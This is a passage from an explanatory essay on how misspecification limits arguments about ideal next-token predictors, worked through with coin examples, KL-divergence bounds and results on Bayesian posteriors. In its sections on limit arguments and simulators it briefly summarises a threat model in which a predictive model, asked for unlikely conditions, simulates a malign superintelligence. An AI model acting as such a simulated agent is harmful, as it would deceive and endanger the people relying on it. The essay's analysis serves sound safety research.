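# What arguments about ideal next-token predictors still show when no model in the class is true

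## What a limit argument about a predictor assumes

A next-token predictor is a model that gives a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To build a large language model, developers first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and then shape it into an assistant. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, often reason about a perfect version of such a predictor. They suppose that with enough data, computing power or size, it would match the true distribution of text or compute exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. They then conclude that it would be safe, or that it would be dangerous.

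Arguments about ideal next-token predictors are limit arguments, which infer how a system behaves from what it would do with unlimited data, compute or capacity. Real predictors are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the process that produced the data. This is expected for web text, since that process includes a few billion people and a lot of spam software. Much of a limit argument depends on ignoring misspecification, which is less obvious. A coin example illustrates most of the assumptions.

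### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and a predictor must state a probability for heads before each flip. The usual training objective is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A forecast of 2/3 gives a loss of 0.41 nats on heads and 1.10 on tails, for an average of 0.637. A forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.693 on every flip, and a forecast of 1/3 gives an average loss of 0.868.

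No forecast does better than 2/3. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the forecast. The expected log loss of q is the entropy of p, which no forecaster can remove, plus the KL divergence, the sum over outcomes of p·ln(p/q). KL divergence is the extra log loss expected from predicting with q when the data come from p. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same exact split for language models. The extra part is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z:

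Σ p·ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p·(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

Reversing the sign shows that the KL divergence is at least zero, with equality only when q equals p. For the coin, a forecast of 1/2 adds 0.057 nats per flip to the expected log loss, and a forecast of 1/3 adds 0.231.

Likewise, after any stretch of text that can occur, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the true conditional distribution of the next token. "True" here means that the distribution matches how often each token actually comes next, whether or not the text is accurate. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a web-trained predictor prompted with "The solution to alignment is:". Even if the network contained a solution, the ideal continuation would be whatever web pages tend to put there, and web pages do not contain one.

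### Two coins and a prior

A model class is the set of distributions a learner can represent or gives prior weight to. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses a class with two members, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one that lands heads with probability 2/3. Nothing favours either coin, so each gets a weight of 1/2, and these weights are the prior.

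After each flip, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's weight by the probability that coin gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. Here every head doubles the odds on the 2/3 coin and every tail halves them, so seven heads and three tails leave the odds at 16 to 1. The posterior predictive is the average of all the models' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After those ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 11/17, or about 0.647.

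The ideal prediction can mean the true conditional distribution (2/3 for this coin) or the exact posterior predictive given the data so far (0.647). Limit arguments use both ideals, sometimes together, and misspecification undermines each at a different point.

### The guarantee when the truth is in the class

A learning problem is realizable if the model class contains the true data-generating process and, for a Bayesian over countably many models, the prior gives that process positive weight. A strong guarantee then holds, and its proof takes a few lines.

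Let μ be the truth, w its prior weight, and ξ(x) the probability that the Bayesian gives in advance to a whole sequence x. That probability is a weighted sum over every model in the class. No term in the sum is negative, so throwing away all of them except the truth's can only make it smaller:

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w)

This holds for every sequence of every length. Now average the left side over sequences drawn from the truth. The result is the KL divergence between μ and ξ over whole sequences, and since the logarithm turns a product of conditional probabilities into a sum, it equals the expected KL errors of the individual forecasts added together:

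expected total KL error over all time ≤ ln(1/w)

In the two-coin class, the total is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, across infinitely many flips. If the truth starts with a weight of one in a million, the total is at most ln(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats. At one in a trillion, the limit is about 27.6 nats. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter uses this bound to limit the number of mistakes. For the one-in-a-million truth, the expected number of times the forecast misses some token's true probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,380, however long the text runs. The proof allows each token's probability to depend on the entire past, which is why people who reason about language find the result so attractive.

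The bound applies to the expected error, so the error on an individual run can exceed it. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) studies a class containing a fair coin, which is the true one, and a coin that always lands heads. Suppose the two start with equal weights and the first ten flips of the fair coin are all heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong coin, and the next forecast alone has a KL error of about 3.1 nats, more than four times the bound on expected total error over all time.

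The argument needs a small change for continuous classes. If the heads probability can be any number between 0 and 1, no single value has positive prior weight, even though the truth is in the class. Hutter shows that, under mild conditions, the total error instead grows with half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. For the 2/3 coin under a uniform prior, the total is about 6.7 nats over the first million flips. The error per flip still goes to zero.

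If the truth is outside the class, then w = 0. The inequality becomes ξ(x) ≥ 0, which is always true, and ln(1/w) is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose the Bayesian with the two biased coins sees a sequence that strictly alternates, starting with heads. The odds go to 2 to 1 in favor of the heads-biased coin after each head and back to even after each tail. The forecast for heads therefore alternates between 1/2 and 5/9, and the average loss is 0.75 nats per flip on a sequence that a correct model would predict with no loss. By the nineteenth flip, this learner has lost more than 13.8 nats, the most it could ever have lost if the correct model had been in the class with a prior weight of one in a million, and its loss keeps growing.

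How badly the forecast does depends on the actual sequence. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* widens the class to coins of every bias. On the alternating coin, the forecast then settles at 1/2, which is as good as any coin in the class can do. But if the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, it puts about 2/3 on the side that just came up, right before a longer run of the other side.

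### Three limits that people run together

"In the limit" can mean unlimited data, unlimited compute or unlimited capacity, and each delivers something different.

Unlimited data removes sampling noise, so a learner that also optimizes perfectly typically ends up at the KL-closest model, the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. But more data does not add models to the class, so a class of biased coins contains the same models after a billion flips of the alternating coin as it did before.

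Unlimited compute gives exact inference, or exact optimization, on the available data. After seven heads in ten flips, the exact answer from the two-coin class is 11/17, and further calculation will not change it to 2/3. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose target is the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset. Training approaches that target "with more compute, not more data".

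For neural networks, unlimited compute may not lead to a single limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss on unseen text could go with unlimited compute. The standard recipe of more passes over the data and more parameters eventually overfitted, and its best loss was 3.75 per token. With far stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an extrapolated 3.43. Averaging ever more separately trained models of 300 million parameters gave an extrapolated loss of 3.34, and increasing both the number of models and their size gave 3.17. The last three figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, but the spread is much larger than the variation of about 0.02 that Kim and colleagues saw when they refitted one of these curves with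 different random seeds. The results differed even though the data and the assumption of unlimited compute were the same, so anyone who appeals to this limit has to say which procedure is used and, for exact Bayesian inference, which prior.

With unlimited capacity, the class contains models arbitrarily close to the truth. *All or None* (2024) considers predictors that represent each context and each token as a vector. It cites a proof that such models can approximate any conditional distribution if the vectors have enough dimensions, though the proof covers real-valued inputs and only probably extends to tokens. The result shows that a good approximation exists in the class, but training still has to find it. A class rich enough to contain every sequence also contains a model that gives probability 1 to the ten recorded flips. That model has zero training loss but may be useless for predicting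 the eleventh flip.

The shortfalls add up, so removing one can leave the error dominated by the others. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the reducible error has a capacity term that shrinks as parameters increase and another term that shrinks as data increase. When one term dominates, shrinking the other barely reduces the error. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) isolates the capacity term in a toy next-token model by fixing a random representation of limited width, which separates what the model cannot represent from what it has not yet learned. Reaching the true distribution requires all three limits at once and a training procedure that makes good use of them. Similarly, Kim and colleagues say the loss in their own curves would equal the entropy of text only if a recipe achieved the best possible error under infinite data and compute.

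### The argument in four steps

Most limit arguments about predictors have this shape:

1. The training objective has an ideal optimum.
2. Training approaches that optimum as data, compute or capacity grows.
3. The optimum has some property S, such as being honest, or being dangerous.
4. So the trained system has S, at least roughly.

Bengio and colleagues offer an optimistic example. They argue that, with enough compute, a safety check built on their predictor approaches the same check built on the exact posterior, so if the exact check keeps harm below a threshold, the real one also does in the limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is pessimistic, arguing that asking a predictive model for more means conditioning on something less likely, which raises the risk that the model simulates something dangerous, such as the output of a malign superintelligence.

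Which step misspecification affects depends on the ideal chosen in step 1. If the ideal is the true distribution, step 2 fails because the class does not contain the distribution that training is supposed to approach. If the ideal is the exact posterior, step 2 can still hold, but step 3 becomes a problem because the case for S usually depends on the posterior being close to the truth. Bengio and colleagues accept that their posterior can be wrong under misspecification, and their formal requirements include a non-empty set of correct models. Step 4 has a gap even without misspecification, since a small average log loss does not guarantee that a predictor shares every property of the ideal that one might care about.

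johnswentworth (2020) gives the standard defence of limit arguments in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*. Data and compute keep getting cheaper, so we can assume unlimited predictive power and ask what still goes wrong, which is the hard part of the problem. A commenter, John Maxwell, replied that some failures appear only in the limit, and that it matters whether they come from scaling any algorithm or from a quirk of the particular ideal. johnswentworth largely agreed. Assuming unlimited resources relaxes the real problem. Every solution to the real problem is still available, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder, and the failure of one ideal algorithm does not mean the problem is hard.

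This defence seems right, though it supports less than people often think. If *no* method works with unlimited resources, none will work with limited ones. But a method that works with unlimited resources may fail without them, so the defence doesn't support optimistic limit arguments. It also doesn't support pessimistic arguments about one particular ideal, such as an exact posterior under a particular prior.

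### Other ways to be wrong

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes misspecification as occurring when a learner is not expressive enough to represent the target distribution. Many bad forecasts have other causes. The forecast of 0.647 after ten flips is off because ten flips are too few, and more flips will fix it. If the class contains 2/3 and the data are plentiful but the search stops at 0.6, the optimization has failed and needs a better search.

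People most often confuse misspecification with the case where several models fit the data equally well. For example, a model in which a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 forever has the same log loss after a thousand flips as one in which the probability switches to 1/3 after a million flips. One of these models may be true and have substantial prior weight, so that nothing is misspecified, but the data still can't distinguish them. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* makes this point about inferring human psychology from internet text, arguing that perfect Bayesian inference would weigh the surviving hypotheses correctly but could still leave a great many of them. The ln(1/w) bound applies here, but it limits only the total error, which could all come just after the millionth flip.

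Misspecification is the error that more data and better optimization cannot remove. Only a different class can reduce it, and researchers disagree about how far. Hutter holds that in a sufficiently large class, assuming the truth is a member "is not a serious constraint". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this assumption, known as realizability, extremely unrealistic, because a learner cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and an AI that is part of the world it predicts would have to model something that contains it.

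## Where the posterior goes when no model is true

Bayes' rule produces a posterior even if every model in the class is wrong. With independent data and finitely many models, the posterior concentrates on the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, if there is just one. The odds in favor of that model grow exponentially with the amount of data, even if it is badly wrong.

### A race between two wrong models

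Suppose the data are independent draws from a true distribution p, and two models q1 and q2 have finite KL divergences D1 and D2 from it. Each observation x multiplies the odds of q1 against q2 by q1(x)/q2(x). After n observations, with prior weights w1 and w2:

ln(odds) = ln(w1/w2) + sum over observations of ln(q1(x)/q2(x))

The terms of the sum are independent and have the same expected value, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches it:

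Σ p·ln(q1/q2) = Σ p·ln(p/q2) − Σ p·ln(p/q1) = D2 − D1

The log odds therefore grow by about D2 − D1 per observation, and the prior only adds a constant. If D1 is smaller, the odds for q1 grow exponentially. In a finite class, the odds for the KL-closest model grow this way against every other model, so its posterior probability goes to 1.

The average rate at which the posterior separates two models depends only on the difference between their divergences from the truth. Two models that are 5.0 and 5.1 nats from the truth separate at the same average rate as two that are 0 and 0.1 nats from it, so a posterior probability near 1 doesn't indicate how well the model fits.

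Suppose a class contains two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.75 coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the actual coin lands heads with probability 0.55, the 0.75 coin is 0.094 nats from the truth and the 0.25 coin is 0.204 nats from it. The log odds for the 0.75 coin then grow by about 0.11 nats per toss on average. Even if that coin had started with a prior weight of one in a million, the two coins would typically reach equal posterior weight after about 126 tosses.

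A typical run of 1,000 tosses has 550 heads and 450 tails. With equal prior weights, the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin are then 3^100 to 1, or about 5 × 10^47. More than 999 in 1,000 runs of this length favour that coin. The learner's forecast is 0.75 to dozens of decimal places, which is 20 percentage points too high, and more data will make the learner more certain without correcting the error.

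Learning has made this forecaster's predictions worse. Before the first toss, the equal weights gave a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected log loss 0.005 nats above the minimum. After 1,000 tosses, the excess is 0.094 nats, almost nineteen times as much.

Bayes' rule is working correctly here. Under the prior, one of the two coins is used for the whole sequence, and the data determine which coin fits better. A model that picks one of the coins at random before every toss would give heads half the time and fit these data much better than either coin, but that model isn't in the class.

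The result isn't specific to Bayesian learners. A learner that just picks the model with the lowest log loss also ends up with the 0.75 coin.

### When the models are equally wrong

Now suppose the actual coin is fair. Both models are 0.144 nats from the truth, so the log odds have no drift. They rise by ln 3, about 1.1, on each head and fall by the same amount on each tail, which makes them a symmetric random walk. With probability 1, such a walk returns to zero infinitely often and goes beyond any fixed distance in both directions. The posterior therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. The expected wait for a return to even odds is infinite, so some swings last extremely long.

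Moderate probabilities become rare. The posterior for the 0.75 coin lies between 1% and 99% in only about one run in eight after 1,000 tosses, and in about one run in 250 after a million. Some proposed repairs shrink every step by a constant factor, which would slow the walk but not stop it.

An equal mixture of the two forecasts is exactly right on every toss. The learner starts with that mixture but moves away from it after the first toss. If that toss is a head, the next forecast is 0.625, and once heads lead tails by four, it is 0.744. Over the first 1,000 tosses, the learner's expected total loss is about 130 nats higher than that of the correct forecast. If one of the two coins had been the true one, the expected excess would have been at most 0.69 nats.

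Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that this can happen in general. Under fairly strong conditions, the posterior for independent data concentrates on the set of KL-closest models, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. But Berk gave an example in which the posterior doesn't converge, in any sense, to a fixed distribution over that set. For the fair coin, the carrier contains both models, so all the weight is on it from the start, but the split between the two models never settles.

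Part of the concentration result needs no assumption about the source of the data. For a sequence of n tosses, a model's log likelihood is −n times the sum of the entropy of the observed frequencies and the model's KL divergence from them. The entropy is the same for every model. So in a finite class, the posterior odds for the best model against any model at least ε nats further from the observed frequencies are at least e^(εn) times the prior odds. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, proved an exponential bound of this kind that also covers infinite classes and holds for every sequence that the class doesn't rule out.

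Their bound covers the models within ε of the best, and they use the same two coins to show why it can't cover the best model alone. Suppose the tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads. After each odd-numbered toss, the 0.75 coin is the unique closest model to the observed frequencies, but the odds in its favour never exceed 3 to 1. The two coins' divergences from those frequencies differ by ln 3 divided by the number of tosses, so the gap shrinks as fast as the tosses accumulate, and the odds don't grow.

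Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar trouble for a long time. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows that if the best-fitting versions of two equally wrong models make different predictions, then in the limit the posterior gives one model probability 1, and which one varies from dataset to dataset. The paper calls this behaviour "ugly". Its main example is a fair coin with two models that set the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each model's posterior probability lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% of datasets of a million.

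They then replaced 0.4 with 0.42, so that one model is slightly less wrong and must eventually get nearly all the posterior probability. With 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of datasets still give the *more* wrong model a posterior above 99%. This rate stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

This happens because the drift is small relative to the noise. The log odds drift towards 0.42 by 0.0074 nats per toss, while each toss moves them by about 0.36. Drift grows in proportion to n and noise in proportion to the square root of n, so the drift doesn't match the typical size of the noise until about 2,400 tosses. By then the noise alone is large enough to push the posterior probability of either model close to 1. If the models are instead 0.4 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, the drift is identical but each toss moves the log odds only about a ninth as much, and Yang and Zhu find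 no such overconfidence.

Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees often give one tree a probability of nearly 100%, and different evolutionary models can give very high probabilities to conflicting trees from the same data. The first such analysis gave one tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genome. To test their explanation for these results, Yang and Zhu simulated genetic sequences from a known tree and analysed them with an evolutionary model that was too simple. With 10,000 sites, the analysis gave a wrong tree more than 99% probability in 16.6% of datasets. With enough data, the analysis does favour the true tree, but a researcher with one dataset can't tell whether it is large enough.

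Oelrich et al. (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, documented the same problem in economics and neuroscience. The posterior often settles on one model when other measures of fit or forecasting ability show no strong preference, and a moderate change in the data can move it to another. A 2024 blog post with the same title notes that statisticians are usually happy with ordinary Bayes for continuous parameters, but that treating discrete models differently is awkward because they can be embedded in a continuous space. With the two coins, allowing every bias from 0.25 to 0.75 removes the problem, but only because the class then contains the true bias.

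Yang and Zhu consider the response that this behavior is "user error" rather than a flaw in Bayes' rule, since the user left out the true model. They reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is still undesirable in a method of inference. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* goes further and treats the tendency to confirm a false model as an unattractive feature of Bayesian science. Whether the user or the rule is at fault matters little for a learner that cannot include the true model. Its posterior probabilities compare the models it has, and it is a mistake to read one of them as the probability that a model is true.

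### Infinitely many models

In an infinite class, the weight of every other model can shrink toward zero relative to the closest model's while those models together keep a lot of weight, because at any point there are some whose weight hasn't yet fallen much. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) gives conditions that prevent this for independent data. The prior must put enough weight on models whose divergence is close to the minimum, and the class must not be too complex.

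Let ε_n be a distance that shrinks as the sample size n grows, but slowly enough that n·ε_n² still goes to infinity. The first condition is that the prior weight near the closest model is at least e^(−L·n·ε_n²) for some constant L. The second is that, at each distance beyond ε_n, the alternatives can be covered by at most e^(n·ε_n²) groups of models, each of which a single statistical test can reject. The evidence against a model at distance ε grows roughly like n·ε², so at a large enough multiple of ε_n it outweighs both the number of groups and the low prior weight near the closest model. The posterior probability of all models beyond that distance then goes to zero.

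In one of their applications, a statistician estimates a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The posterior can still converge to the correct curve, because the KL-closest model has the right curve even though its noise distribution is wrong. The posterior may be less reliable for other purposes, such as giving a margin of error for the curve.

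*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives two counterexamples showing that, without the complexity condition, it isn't enough for the prior to give weight to models with nearly minimal divergence.

In one of them, the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the KL-closest model is uniform between 0 and 2, with a divergence of ln 2. The prior puts its weight on a series of other models. Their density between 0 and 1 rises towards 1/2, and the rest of their probability lies between 1 and 1.5. Their divergences fall towards ln 2, so the prior has weight arbitrarily close to the minimum. Yet the models don't approach the closest one, which puts a quarter of its probability between 1.5 and 2, where they put none. Outcomes in that range never occur, so this difference doesn't affect log loss on the data.

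The other example adds models that do resemble the closest one. Each has a gap just below 1 where it assigns no probability, so a single observation there eliminates it. The true distribution is so concentrated near 1 that the data eliminate these models faster than exponentially, and only those with ever smaller gaps survive. A second family puts slightly too little probability between 0 and 1 and the rest on some distant whole number. The data count against these models only slowly, so the posterior concentrates on them, although they look nothing like the closest model. The prior gave weight to models with a similar divergence to the closest one and to models with a similar shape, but these were different models.

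Ramamoorthi and colleagues also identify cases where the simple condition is enough. If the class is closed under mixing, meaning that any average of its models is also in it, the posterior converges to the closest model in a weak sense. If the class is compact (roughly, finitely many models can approximate every model in it to any chosen accuracy), the convergence is stronger. In both cases they measure closeness in a way that ignores outcomes with zero true probability, so the disagreement in the first counterexample does not count. The two-coin class is not closed under mixing, since the average of its members is a fair coin, which is not in the class.

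### Data that depend on the past

The results so far assume independent observations, so they don't cover text, where each token depends on earlier ones. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaced the law of large numbers with a weaker requirement. Each model assigns a probability to the data so far. The log of the ratio of that probability to the true one, divided by the number of observations, must converge to −h, where h is the model's divergence rate, the long-run KL divergence per observation.

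Under this and several further conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the lowest divergence rate. If a model's rate exceeds the minimum by J, its weight shrinks roughly as e^(−J·t) over t observations. Shalizi compares this to natural selection without mutation, because the fitter hypotheses come to dominate but no new ones appear.

The further conditions limit how much prior weight can go to models whose log likelihoods settle slowly. They depend on the true process as well as the prior, so nobody can check them from the prior alone, and a prior that works for one source of data may fail for another. Some sequences, such as the earlier one with runs that double in length, fail even the basic requirement. It is an open question whether web text meets it, because what people write about keeps changing.

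Shalizi's main example shows that good forecasts don't require true beliefs. The true process emits zeros and ones, and the ones always come in blocks of even length. The class contains every model that predicts the next symbol from a finite number of previous symbols and gives every symbol a positive probability. None of these models is true, because what can come next depends on whether the number of ones so far in the block is odd or even, and the symbols a model uses don't show this once the block is longer than its memory.

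Models with longer memories can approximate the true process better, and their divergence rates can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no model in the class reaches zero. So the posterior probability of each fixed model goes to zero, and the posterior moves towards longer and longer memories. The average forecast error still goes to zero. But every model in the class gives some probability to the pattern 010, a block with a single one, which the true process can't produce, so the learner remains certain that 010 is possible after any amount of data.

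When the lowest divergence rate in the class is above zero, Shalizi also states a bound on individual forecasts. In the long run, the squared Hellinger distance (a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the posterior predictive and the true distribution of the next symbol is at most that rate. The bound holds for independent draws from a fixed distribution, but for other data it can't hold at every step, because the proof treats a long-run average as if it applied to each step.

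A low divergence rate limits the average error but still allows large errors in rare contexts. For example, suppose the class contains only a fair coin, and the actual tosses are fair except that every hundredth one is always heads. The divergence rate is ln 2 divided by 100, or 0.007 nats per toss, but the squared Hellinger distance on every hundredth toss is 0.59.

### What survives on every sequence

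The realizable guarantee came from a sum over models, by discarding every term except the truth's. The same step works with any other term. With ξ(x) as before, for any model q in the class with prior weight w:

ξ(x) ≥ w·q(x), and therefore −ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln q(x) + ln(1/w)

The left side of the second inequality is the total log loss of the Bayesian's forecasts. So on any sequence, the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that of any model in the class by at most ln(1/w), where w is that model's prior weight. The inequality doesn't involve a true distribution, and it doesn't require independence, stable frequencies or convergence of the posterior.

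In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant use this property to argue that Bayesian reasoning can make sense without realizability. They suggest treating the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each. An expert who keeps predicting better than the learner gains trust, and the learner ends up copying that expert before the shortfall passes ln(1/w).

The guarantee is relative to the experts, though, and the experts may all be bad. Subtract the log loss of the true process from both sides, and the Bayesian's excess over the truth splits into two parts:

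excess over the truth ≤ (loss of q − loss of the truth) + ln(1/w)

The theorem bounds only the second part, which stays constant. The first part grows in proportion to the length of the data if q has a positive divergence rate. In expectation, the average excess per observation is at most the divergence rate of the best model plus a term that shrinks to zero. This also gives the averaged version of Shalizi's forecast bound, at least for countable classes, because squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence.

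For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.55, the 0.75 model has an expected excess of 93.9 nats over 1,000 tosses. The Bayesian with two coins is therefore guaranteed an expected excess of at most 94.6 nats, and its actual expected excess is almost exactly that. Someone who ignored the data and always forecast 0.5 would have an expected excess of 5.0 nats. The alternating sequence from the previous section is a more extreme case. Each time the learner there returns to even odds, its total loss equals that of each of its coins, so it has lost nothing relative to the class, even though a correct model would predict the sequence perfectly.

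Adding a better expert helps and has little downside. If the two-coin learner gives a fair coin a prior weight of 1/100, the inequality limits its expected excess over those 1,000 tosses to 5.0 + 4.6 = 9.6 nats. Biologists have tried a similar remedy by giving prior weight to trees in which several branches split at one point. Yang and Zhu point out that such trees may not be biologically plausible and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior. An implausible expert that predicts well is less of a problem for a forecaster, since the bound concerns only predictions.

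Demski and Garrabrant warn that when no model in the class is true, anyone who wants more than low log loss may be disappointed. The posterior may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Inferences about hidden variables and causes can fail too. The two coins produce the first two failures. These failures aren't inevitable, and the curve-fitting result of Kleijn and van der Vaart shows that a misspecified learner can get some quantities exactly right. But we can't use the log-loss inequality to work out whether a particular learner has failed in these ways. We can't use the observed loss either, because nobody knows the entropy of a source like human text well enough to subtract it.

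## What the closest model can get wrong

The KL-closest model has the smallest *average* error in its class. For text, the average is over contexts, a context being everything that comes before the next token:

average divergence = Σ p(c) · (KL divergence between the true and forecast distributions after c)

Here p(c) is the share of training tokens that follow context c. A context that precedes one token in a million gets a weight of one in a million, even if an error there would be a disaster.

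The error in any context c can be as large as the average divergence divided by p(c). If the average is 0.012 nats, the error could be up to 12 nats in a context that comes up once in 1,000 tokens and up to 12,000 nats in one that comes up once in a million. A context that never comes up has no weight in the average, so the forecast there can be anything.

### Better on average, worse where it is rare

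Suppose a class contains only two models, and one context in 1,000 is of an unusual kind. Their errors, in nats per token, are:

| | Common contexts | Rare context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.0120 |
| Model B | 0.013 | 0 | 0.0130 |

An error of 2.0 nats is large, equivalent to giving a 13.5% probability to a token that is certain to come next. Model B is exactly right in the rare context and only slightly worse than A elsewhere, but A has the lower average error.

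About 1,000 of every million tokens come from the rare context, and A loses 2,000 nats to B on them. A gains about 3,000 nats on the other 999,000 tokens, so it leads by about 1,000 nats overall, and a Bayesian who started with even odds favours A by roughly 10^433 to 1. The data contained plenty of evidence that B predicts better in the rare context, but A's gains in the common contexts outweighed it.

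A model with A's forecasts in common contexts and B's in the rare one would beat both, but the class doesn't contain it. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this class, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that neural networks still face such trade-offs, at least at modest sizes. They invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained networks on a mixture of these biographies and web text.

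A network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the training tokens or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share was above about 30%. At a quarter, each biography accounts for less than one token in a million. Gu and colleagues kept training with the share at 20% until the network had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. They found similar thresholds when they tested whether networks learned to calculate the slope of a line through two points.

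Their explanation is that a network with limited capacity gets the lowest average loss by using it wherever it reduces the loss most. When biographies make up less than some share of the training data, the capacity reduces the loss more if it is used on other data. At that threshold the best allocation changes abruptly, much as the better choice can jump from A to B. Gu and colleagues also found that networks memorised significantly more biographies in total when trained on only a random subset of them, so that each one recurred more often.

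The threshold falls as networks grow, so scale helps with any particular rare subject. The largest network in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the thresholds for leading models must be much lower. But there will always be rarer subjects, and the prompts that matter most in alignment arguments are about things that have never happened.

### When the mix of contexts changes

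If the rare context makes up more than about 0.15% of cases, B has the lower average and becomes the closest model, even though the class and the true distribution after each context stay the same.

The same thing happens with continuous parameters. Suppose a forecaster predicts tosses of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and every model in the class gives both coins the same probability of heads. In the closest model, that probability is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, weighted by how often each coin is tossed. It is 0.899 if the second coin accounts for one toss in 1,000, and 0.55 if it accounts for half.

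If the class had a separate probability for each coin, it would contain the truth, and the closest model would be 0.9 and 0.2 for any mix in which both coins came up. The same holds for any realizable class, because the true model has zero divergence in every context and therefore the lowest possible average under any weights. Tian (2024) works through linear regression in *Lecture 3*. If the model is correct, the expected squared error under a new mix of inputs exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount inversely proportional to the number of observations.

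Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows how to adapt to a different mix of contexts. With a misspecified model and plenty of data, it is best to weight each observation by the frequency of its context in the setting of interest, divided by that context's frequency in the data. If the rare context makes up 1% of cases in the setting of interest, each rare example counts about ten times. A's weighted average error is then 0.030 and B's is 0.013, so B is clearly better. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best.

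Reweighting requires knowing the mix of contexts in which people will use the model. It also requires examples from every context that matters, because no weight can make up for a context with no examples. With moderate amounts of data, Shimodaira recommends weights between equal weighting and full reweighting.

Developers of language models choose the mix of training text when they decide which web pages to keep and how often to repeat them. When no model in the class is true, adding more recipes to the training data can change the ideal forecasts for legal documents, because both kinds of text share the model's limited capacity. This wouldn't happen if the class contained the truth. So good training runs on different mixes can approach different ideal predictors.

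### Prompts about worlds that never happened

An influential idea from 2022 is to treat a language model as a simulator. On this view, the trained network resembles a law of physics, and generating text means applying that law repeatedly, one token at a time. The characters in the text may have goals, but the law that produces them doesn't need any, just as people have goals although physics has none.

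There are serious reasons to trust such a simulator in new situations. Log loss rewards correct conditional probabilities, so training pushes the model directly towards the right rule. Language can describe an enormous number of situations with a limited vocabulary, so a good predictor has to learn patterns that carry over to new combinations. Most prompts people write appear nowhere in the training data, yet models continue them coherently. Supporters infer that a good enough predictor could simulate situations nobody has recorded.

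Supporters have also pointed out that a short text leaves out most of what determined how it really continued. They note that several rules might predict the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and that it's unclear how a powerful simulator would respond to a prompt unlike anything it was trained on. Critics add that networks may solve many prediction problems without simulating whatever produced the text. The two sides disagree about how networks work internally, but both accounts require the forecasts after unusual prompts to be right.

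*Conditioning Predictive Models* turns the idea into a plan. It treats a trained model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will record, where the cameras are the whole process that turns the world into training data. A prompt is then an observation. An ideal predictor would infer which states of the world most likely led to that observation, then predict what the cameras would record next. For example, a prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so nobody is building powerful AI. The model could then predict years of alignment research by people in that world, which we could read and use.

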